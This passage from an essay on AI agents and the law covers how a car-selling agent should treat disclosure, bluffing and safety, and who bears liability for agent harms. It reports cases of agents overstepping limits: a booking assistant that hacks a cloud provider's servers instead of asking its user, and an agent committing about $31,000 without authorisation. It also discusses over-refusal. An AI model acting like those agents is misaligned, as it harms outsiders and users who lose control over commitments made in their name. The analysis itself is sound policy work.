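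If the agent explains an action before taking it ("I am about to promise Omar a one-year warranty because he asked for one"), Dana has a chance to stop the promise before Omar relies on it. An explanation afterwards helps her undo the promise, but that can hurt Omar if, for example, he has already sold his old van. A reasonable design would let her reverse an action freely until the other person has been told about it, and after that only if he agrees or the law gives her a right to cancel.

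A case Desai and Riedl mention shows a better response to a mistake that customers have already seen. An entrepreneur used AI tools to run a shopping site, and the software quoted some wrong prices. He honoured those prices, so the business that had chosen the software bore the cost, and he kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

Some products already include a check before the agent acts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", AI agents that run continuously and have their own computers. Users set rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Whether such a check protects outsiders depends on what it covers. If it tests only whether Dana has allowed test drives, it will approve unlocking the van, so it would also have to test whether the van is safe.

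### Dana's van, sold by an AI agent

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. Some of the questions in Dana's sale are easy, but reasonable designers could disagree about others.

Like a careful human broker, the AI agent can decline to discuss the van's history and suggest an inspection. It should not deny the accident, which both companies' rules forbid, or mislead Omar with a half-truth.

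But if AI agents say "no accidents" whenever a van has a clean record and "I can't discuss that" whenever it doesn't, buyers will soon learn what the second answer means. Dana may lawfully tell her agent not to discuss the van's history, but that instruction will then achieve little. A designer could have the agent decline questions about history in every sale, though this would make it less useful to honest sellers and their customers. Alternatively, the designer could have it disclose any known accident when asked, and tell sellers this before they sign up. The law permits both designs. The second seems better for a public marketplace, where buyers cannot easily check what they hear and sellers can choose another service. For a private assistant, it is more reasonable to follow Dana's instruction and warn her that Omar may infer there was an accident.

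Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. If the message is "don't mention the collision", many of them are sellers who only want to avoid volunteering bad news, which is usually legal, so the agent should not treat Dana as a fraudster. It should explain that it can stay quiet about the collision within legal limits but won't deny it.

The agent should keep Dana's $15,500 minimum confidential. If Omar asks for her lowest price, the agent can reply, "I can't share that, but you're welcome to make an offer." Designers may disagree about whether it can also say, falsely, that she won't accept less than $17,000. Most courts would tolerate this from a human. A designer who allows it could argue that buyers expect bluffing and that Dana shouldn't get a weaker negotiator because she chose software.

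Anthropic replies that Claude talks to so many people that one convenient lie can damage trust in everything else it says. That is a good reason for a stricter rule than the one for humans. The stricter rule may even benefit sellers, because buyers can believe an agent known never to bluff when it says there is another offer, though Dana might still get less for this van.

The agent should say at the start that it is an AI acting for Dana, whether or not a statute requires it. Omar can then decide how far to trust its answers and knows whom to hold responsible. Some sellers have good reason to hide their names from strangers, for example because they are being stalked. In that case, the agent could say it acts for "the owner" while answering enquiries, and give the name before Omar commits to anything.

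The agent should be equally open about its authority. If it can accept a price but cannot give a warranty, it should say so when Omar asks for one, then pass the request to Dana. This matters more for software than for a human broker, because Omar cannot claim compensation from a program if the warranty turns out to be worthless.

A human broker can interrupt a buyer who starts to reveal a secret limit, but an AI agent receives the whole message at once. The agent should therefore tell every bidder in its first message that it passes everything they say about the sale to Dana, but will keep their offers secret from other buyers if they ask. Lee can then decide what to reveal.

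When Lee offers $16,400 in confidence, the agent should tell Dana and keep the figure from Omar. The safest way is to handle each buyer in a separate conversation. The program writing to Omar then never receives Lee's figure and can't reveal it, which makes this more reliable than KPMG's barrier between colleagues. Designers may differ over what Dana can do next. She can refuse to sell to Omar for less than $16,400, since she has a better offer. But if she tells the agent to demand exactly $16,401, Omar may guess Lee's figure. I would let her set a new minimum but have the agent avoid using the bid itself to bargain.

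The agent should not unlock the van while the brakes are dangerous, even if Dana tells it to. It should tell her why and offer to book the repair. An instruction to "take care" is not enough, because tests have shown that agents can read a rule and break it anyway. The app that unlocks the van should require confirmation that no safety report is outstanding, to protect the pedestrian even if the agent overlooks the garage's email.

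Suppose Dana responds by offering to hand Omar the keys herself. A broker who had only advertised the van would probably have no duty to warn him, though the law would permit it. The agent should tell Omar that the garage has reported a brake problem. Some designers would instead have it withdraw and say nothing, out of respect for Dana's confidence and because it could be wrong. But Omar is about to drive the van, the information comes from a document, and if it is out of date he loses only the time it takes to check. The warning also gives the pedestrian some protection, although Omar might ignore it.

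Calling the police is different because the agent may not know whether Dana has repaired the brakes since the report, and a mistaken call could cause her serious trouble. A deployer that wants its agent to report dangers should set up a channel to a human who can look at the evidence first. A person who clearly sees an immediate threat to life might not wait, and designers could reasonably make an exception for that case.

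### Objections

Legal uncertainty makes it harder for an agent to follow the law. Courts disagree about which defects a seller must disclose, and Dana's van might be in one state and Omar in another. Human brokers face the same problem and still complete sales. Where the laws differ, an agent can often satisfy all of them by disclosing a little more or asking Dana to get advice. If one law requires what another forbids, a human has to choose. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the difficulty by concentrating on core parts of criminal and constitutional law, but this leaves out many of the private duties most important to Omar and Lee.

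A more practical worry is that AI agents will refuse too often. An agent that stopped work at every legal doubt would be useless, and Anthropic says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It wants Claude to avoid mistakes such as citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent and asking too many questions. Agency law can help because it gives agents considerable freedom to serve their principals. Dana's agent can keep her secrets, bargain hard and say nothing about most faults that Omar could find for himself. It has to refuse only the lie or the unsafe test drive, and can carry on with the rest of the sale. In the scraping tests, giving agents legal materials made them break fewer rules and also refuse fewer permitted tasks, so following the rules and being helpful need not conflict.

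Under most of these rules, users get as much from an AI agent as they would be entitled to from a human one, which answers an objection that they are paying for an agent that puts strangers ahead of them. A user cannot complain of disloyalty, for example, when an agent declines to commit fraud. The complaint is fairer where a developer goes beyond the law, as Anthropic does on bluffing, and such a developer should tell customers before they rely on the product. If one company's agents refuse to deceive buyers and a competitor's do not, dishonest sellers will choose the competitor. Published aims cannot prevent that, which is the strongest reason for making at least the basic duties a legal requirement.

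If AI agents reported suspected fraud, most of their accusations could be false even if the agents were fairly accurate. Suppose agents handle a million sales, and the seller commits a serious fraud in one of every thousand. The agents detect 95% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 1% of the honest sellers. They would report 950 guilty sellers and 9,990 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false. People would also confide less in software that might report them. The court in *Tarasoff* accepted similar drawbacks for the sake of saving lives. That reasoning is convincing for a brief warning to a driver, but much less so for thousands of fraud reports to the police.

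Another objection is that the law sets the wrong standard. It can be too low, since it lets Dana stay silent while Omar overpays, and some governments have laws that a decent person would refuse to follow. It can also be too high, because people routinely break minor rules, and a program that obeyed every one could be more rigid than legislators expected. Anthropic instead tries to train good judgement, with the rule of law as one value among several. But a critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, questions whose ethics Anthropic's constitution contains and describes it as aggressively Western and liberal. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate standard than values a company has chosen.

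That argument works better for prohibitions than for everything else an agent does. Omar never agreed to Anthropic's values, but he and Dana both live under laws against fraud and dangerous driving, and neither should be able to escape those laws by using software. Where the law leaves people free to choose, a developer can add a stricter rule, such as a ban on bluffing, if it discloses the rule. It should be more hesitant to give an agent the power to punish or report people, because they have no say in the rule and may have no way to appeal.

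## Dividing liability among users, deployers and developers

Even a carefully built AI agent will sometimes cause a loss, and somebody has to bear it. When a human agent commits a tort, the victim can sue the agent and often the principal too. If the pedestrian has no claim against Dana because she was careful, he can still sue the broker who handed over the keys. An AI agent has no money and no legal duties, so the victim cannot recover anything from the agent itself.

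Replacing a human broker with an AI agent affects safety as well as compensation, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a broker a reason to refuse an unsafe test drive but has no effect on software. Unless the law makes the user, the deployer or the developer liable for the harm the broker would have been liable for, the victim bears that loss.

### What the victim has to prove

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who gains a reason to take care |
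|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A particular person or firm owed a duty of care and was careless, and this caused the loss | Anyone a court might find careless, but only up to the standard the court sets |
| Vicarious liability of the user or deployer | The AI agent was doing that party's work, and a human who did the same would have committed a tort | The user or deployer, who can choose, restrict and check the agent |
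| Product liability of the developer | The agent was a defective product, and the defect caused the harm | The developer |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm | Whoever the law names, usually the developer |

Negligence is the ordinary rule, but IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to prove. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, convened more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta, who worked through a hypothetical case. Alice tells her AI assistant, supplied by Company Y, to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has also told it to ask her before doing anything high-impact. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud provider, which is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up,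 so it hacks into the provider's servers. The provider loses money, and other customers' documents become public, which leads to identity theft.

The victims would have to show that someone was careless. The developer may have been careless in training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and Company Y may have tested it too little. The firm that supplied the browser tool can reply that the tool clicked where the model directed it. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and watching the agent all night would defeat the purpose of having one. Everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would get no compensation.

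Courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, so it may not help a defendant to argue that nobody would expect a booking assistant to hack a server. A company that uses a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it never imagines the agent stealing from other users' accounts. It is harder to say what types of harm are foreseeable from an assistant that can do almost anything. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows AI agents are unpredictable, so everyone who builds or uses one has accepted the risk. That reasoning would make nearly every loss foreseeable, and is in effect an argument for strict liability.

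Vicarious liability would make most of this inquiry unnecessary, but American courts would first have to extend section 7.07 to software. The cloud provider would only have to show that the agent was doing Alice's task and that a human assistant who broke into the servers would have committed a tort. But Alice would owe damages for something she had tried to prevent, and she probably could not pay them. The rule is much more appropriate for a business that runs AI agents for profit than for Alice.

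Product liability is often less strict than it sounds. In the United States, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from its design. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts would typically treat an AI system's mistakes as design defects, so the claimant would still have to argue about what was reasonable. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would make more developers strictly liable, but the claimant would still have to prove that the data was inadequate, and IMDA's group noted that nobody can say definitively how many examples are enough.

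Product liability also excludes purely financial loss. It could help the pedestrian, but not Omar if he overpays for the van.

Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the agent caused the harm. Some members of IMDA's group compared AI agents to the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), whose owner was liable without proof of negligence after it flooded a neighbour's mine. Others objected to classing AI agents with dangerous things and worried that the rule would treat firms that invest in safety the same as firms that don't. A firm that halves its accidents also halves what it pays, so that worry is overstated. Open-ended liability is a more serious concern, and the group discussed limiting the rule to high-risk uses or to consumer products, or capping the amount owed.

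### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why it matters who is liable. Suppose an AI agent handles sales and, in 2% of them, causes a third party to lose $20,000, an expected loss of $400 per sale. The developer can add a safeguard for $100 per sale, or the user can check each sale for $250. Either precaution cuts the rate to 0.5% and the expected loss to $100, and taking both cuts them no further.

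| Who must pay the victim | What that party does | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Adds the safeguard | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| User who can pay in full | Checks each sale | $250 | $100 | $350 |
| User with only $2,000 | Nothing | $0 | $400 | $400 |

The developer adds the safeguard because $200 is less than $400. A solvent user checks because $350 is also less than $400. A user with only $2,000 cannot lose more than that, so they expect to pay $40 if they do nothing (2% of $2,000) and $260 if they check ($250 plus 0.5% of $2,000). So they do nothing, and victims bear the other $360 of the expected loss.

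A negligence rule could also lead the developer to add the safeguard, since spending $100 prevents $300 in losses. But a developer that had added it would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, so victims would bear the remaining $100 in losses. The developer would also have too little reason to limit how widely people use the agent. If using the agent is worth $150 more per sale than using a broker, society loses $50 on each sale, because the safeguard and the remaining accidents together cost $200. The developer would still go ahead, because it pays only the $100 for the safeguard.

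Bargaining can remove the difference between making the developer liable and making a solvent user liable. With the safeguard, the user's expected liability is $100, instead of the $350 they would otherwise spend, so they would pay up to $250 for it. The safeguard costs the developer $100, so any price between $100 and $250 leaves both better off, and the total cost falls to $200. The example follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain easily will reach the cheapest arrangement whoever is liable.

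For this to happen, the user has to know about the risk, be able to tell whether the safeguard works, and have some power to negotiate. A marketplace that runs 10,000 sales a year might be able to bargain for the safeguard, which would reduce its costs by up to $1.5 million. Dana could not, because she is selling one van on the developer's standard terms. Herbosch doubts that such bargaining works well for AI, partly because developers cannot fully predict how their own systems will behave and so cannot tell users exactly what they are buying.

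Bargaining does not help if the user has only $2,000. The safeguard would save that user $30, so they would not pay $100 for it. It would save victims $270, but victims are not part of the negotiation and don't know in advance that they will be harmed.

The example favours developer liability because the developer's precaution is cheaper. If the user's check cost $50, making a solvent user liable would reduce the total to $150. The user's precaution will often be cheaper when the danger depends on something only the user knows, such as whether a garage has repaired the brakes.

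### Proposals for dividing the loss

Kolt would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. In the worked example, both criteria favor holding the developer liable if the user has only $2,000. Kolt warns against relying on how much control the user exercised, because people could then avoid liability by not controlling their AI agents. Using resources as a criterion is the weak point of this approach, since a rich developer could end up paying for accidents that only the user could have prevented. A firm's wealth is a better reason to make it pay the victim first than to make it bear the final loss.

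Agency law expects more care from an agent with special skills. Kolt points out that if the same standard applied to AI agents, large developers might avoid building specialised ones and leave medical or legal agents to smaller companies with less money for safety.

Herbosch starts with victims who never chose to deal with AI, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. Leaving the loss with the cyclist does not prevent accidents, because the cyclist doesn't know the software is there. Herbosch would therefore give such victims a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The developer would generally be strictly liable, while the deployer would owe a duty of care that became more demanding the more it knew about the system. A doctor using a simple scan-classifying tool whose supplier had fully explained its limits would be close to strictly liable for relying on it. The driver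 of the car would owe a less demanding duty, because nobody can fully understand how the car might fail.

This gives developers a good reason to explain their products, but it also gives them a reason to issue too many warnings. IMDA's group feared that every company would disclaim every risk until the user was responsible for everything. A warning that the agent sometimes ignores instructions to ask before acting might increase Alice's duty, but a warning that "agents can act unpredictably" should not, because she can't act on it.

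In *Acting with AI*, Yao proposes finding the step that caused the harm and asking whether it was a means to the user's goal. In one case, taken from a March 2026 *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao reasons that Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the payment. Responsibility could therefore fall on the firms that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, unless Heyneman had knowingly given it that power.

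If the agent had abandoned the user's goal, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. This is better for victims than the rule for human employees, under which victims can often sue only the employee if the employee acts entirely outside the job. But it depends on a stricter kind of product liability than American courts usually apply to designs. Yao also relies on the independent-contractor test, so a user who says "get me into Davos" may be safer from liability than one who gives careful instructions, which is the incentive Kolt warns about. Yao partly addresses this by requiring agents to get confirmation before any high-risk step, which would return the decision to the user.

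The proposal in IMDA's discussion that would help victims most is a procedural one, in which a statute would require one firm to compensate the victim first and then let it recover shares from the others. In Alice's case, Company Y would be the natural choice to pay first. Working out the companies' shares could take years of technical evidence, but the victims would already have been compensated.

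### Contracts that move the loss

Under Company Y's terms, users remain responsible for whatever the agent does. Such a term may decide whether Alice or the company bears the loss, but it does not bind the cloud provider or its customers, who never agreed to it. IMDA's group thought a disclaimer might still affect whether Company Y owed outsiders a duty of care. Such an effect is hard to justify when the outsider has never seen the disclaimer and gained nothing from it.

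Contracts can still affect victims, because they influence who takes care. Suppose the developer in the worked example is liable to victims but the user has promised to indemnify it. If the user is solvent, the developer has no reason to add the safeguard unless the user pays for it. The user checks each sale instead, and the total cost is $350. If the user has only $2,000, the developer can recover no more than that. The developer then expects to bear $360 without the safeguard and $190 with it, so it adds the safeguard. An indemnity therefore weakens the developer's incentive most when the user can pay.

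The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted model state bills that would cancel many of these terms. One would void any contract that requires others to indemnify a frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced models). This rule makes sense for consumers and small firms that cannot negotiate, but it is less clearly right for a bank that knows its own operations better than the developer does and accepts the risk in exchange for a lower price.

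### Insurance and records

Insurance could solve the problem of the user with $2,000, but only if the law made it compulsory. Full cover would cost at least $400 per sale, and a user wouldn't pay that to avoid an expected liability of $40. If users had to buy it, an insurer could charge about $100 for an agent with the safeguard and $400 for one without. The user would then pay the developer $100 for the safeguard, because it would cut the premium by about $300. This works only if the insurer can tell the two agents apart, since a user who pays the same premium either way gains nothing by buying the safeguard.

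Yao suggests basing premiums on features such as confirmation before large payments, and notes that insurers already sell AI liability policies. HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced one for small businesses in March 2026. But liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so if Dana had ordered the lie, her insurer might pay Omar nothing.

All these rules depend on records. To show what went wrong, a victim may need the user's instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, its permissions and any approvals it received. In Dana's case, a log could show that the agent opened the garage's email an hour before unlocking the van. Kolt also discusses identifiers that would show outsiders that an AI agent was involved.

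The company that holds the log is often the one the victim wants to sue. If a company failed to keep proper records, *Acting with AI* would let courts presume facts against it or require it to disprove its responsibility. Herbosch also favours shifting the burden of proof, partly because this would encourage companies to keep better logs. Both ideas seem fair to outsiders, who cannot create the records. They are harsher on a user like Dana, who has no say in what her software records, so the penalty should fall on the firm that controls the logging.

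Logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Alice's agent wrote that it knew it should ask her but decided not to wait. If that is true, clearer instructions from her would probably have made no difference, but an agent's written reasoning is not always reliable. The reason matters less under strict liability, because the victim does not need to explain the agent's behaviour.

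### The law in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Until then, the 1985 rules apply. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

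Despite its broad treatment of software, the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and lost or corrupted data they do not use professionally. The pedestrian could claim under it if the agent that unlocked the van was defective. Omar could not use it to recover the extra money he paid, and Alice's cloud provider could not claim under it because it is a company.

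The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. A victim with a purely financial loss must therefore rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

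### Proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on who pays when an AI agent harms an outsider. The closest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help Hugging Face, which would no longer have to prove that OpenAI was careless or knew what its models were doing. The Act's effect would depend heavily on whose intentions counted. If only the developer's intentions counted, the developer might have to pay for a lie that Dana ordered.

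The bill would also let states adopt stronger protections and would create civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such penalties can deter developers but do not normally compensate victims.

Other proposals differ on how much a victim would have to prove:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. On the day Trahan released it, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
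- A Senate draft from September would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Victims could lose by this if it overrode laws such as California's AB 316.
- The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue developers for defective designs. Under the text on congress.wiki, a claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the risk. The $100 safeguard would be such a design, but the victim would have to find out that it existed.
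- The RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published their models' evaluation results, limits and known failures, as VentureBeat explains. Professionals who used the models would remain liable.

The RISE Act shows the difference between informing users and preventing harm. In the worked example, a developer could publish the 2% failure rate and leave out the safeguard. A large firm might then demand the safeguard, while a small one would either spend $250 on its own check or take the risk.

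The Future of Life Institute has two model bills for state legislatures, one on strict liability and one on product liability. The strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help a buyer who had lost $20,000. Under the product liability bill, the developer counts as the manufacturer. The institute says courts would consider the model's control mechanisms, security and testing when deciding whether it was defective. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full damages from one of them, which could then seek the others' shares.

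### Innovation, open models and misuse

Critics usually object that strict liability would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a product worth more than that harm should still be profitable. This reply assumes that the developer can charge for most of the product's benefits. Herbosch gives the example of AI that speeds up drug research, which largely benefits future patients. Suppose such a system creates $300 in benefits and $200 in costs per use, but the developer and its customers receive only $150 of the benefits. They would abandon it, even though society gains $100 from each use.

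Herbosch would address this with subsidies or compulsory insurance, which seems better than leaving injured people to finance the research. The objection is much weaker for an AI agent that sells vans, because the benefits go mostly to the seller and the agent's supplier, who can reasonably pay for its mistakes.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into these rules. A developer that offers its model only through its own service can monitor use and cut off a dangerous customer. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can do neither, and users can remove its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's proposed bill would still make the developer strictly liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. The argument for this is that the developer chose to release the model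 knowing it could not be recalled. The bill exempts universities and applies only to frontier developers. But even a large company might be unable to insure against everything strangers could do with its model, and might stop releasing its models for download.

For ordinary losses, it makes more sense for liability to start with the business that turns an open model into a working agent, since it chooses the tools and permissions. The revised European directive takes a similar approach, exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity but making a manufacturer that builds such software into its product liable for the result. The original developer should still be liable for defects present at release. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for a badly trained model by letting people download it.

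The last objection is that developers should not have to pay for users who misuse their tools. It is right about who should finally bear the loss. If Dana orders a lie, she should reimburse any developer that has to compensate Omar, and Herbosch would not let careless deployers pass their losses to the developer either. It is less convincing as a complete defence against the victim's claim, because American law sometimes holds people liable for negligently making another person's wrongdoing possible, and a developer can foresee that some sellers will ask for lies. If its agent lies on request when competitors' agents refuse, the developer could have taken a precaution and did not. A developer whose agent refused until Dana found an elaborate way around the refusal has a much better defence.
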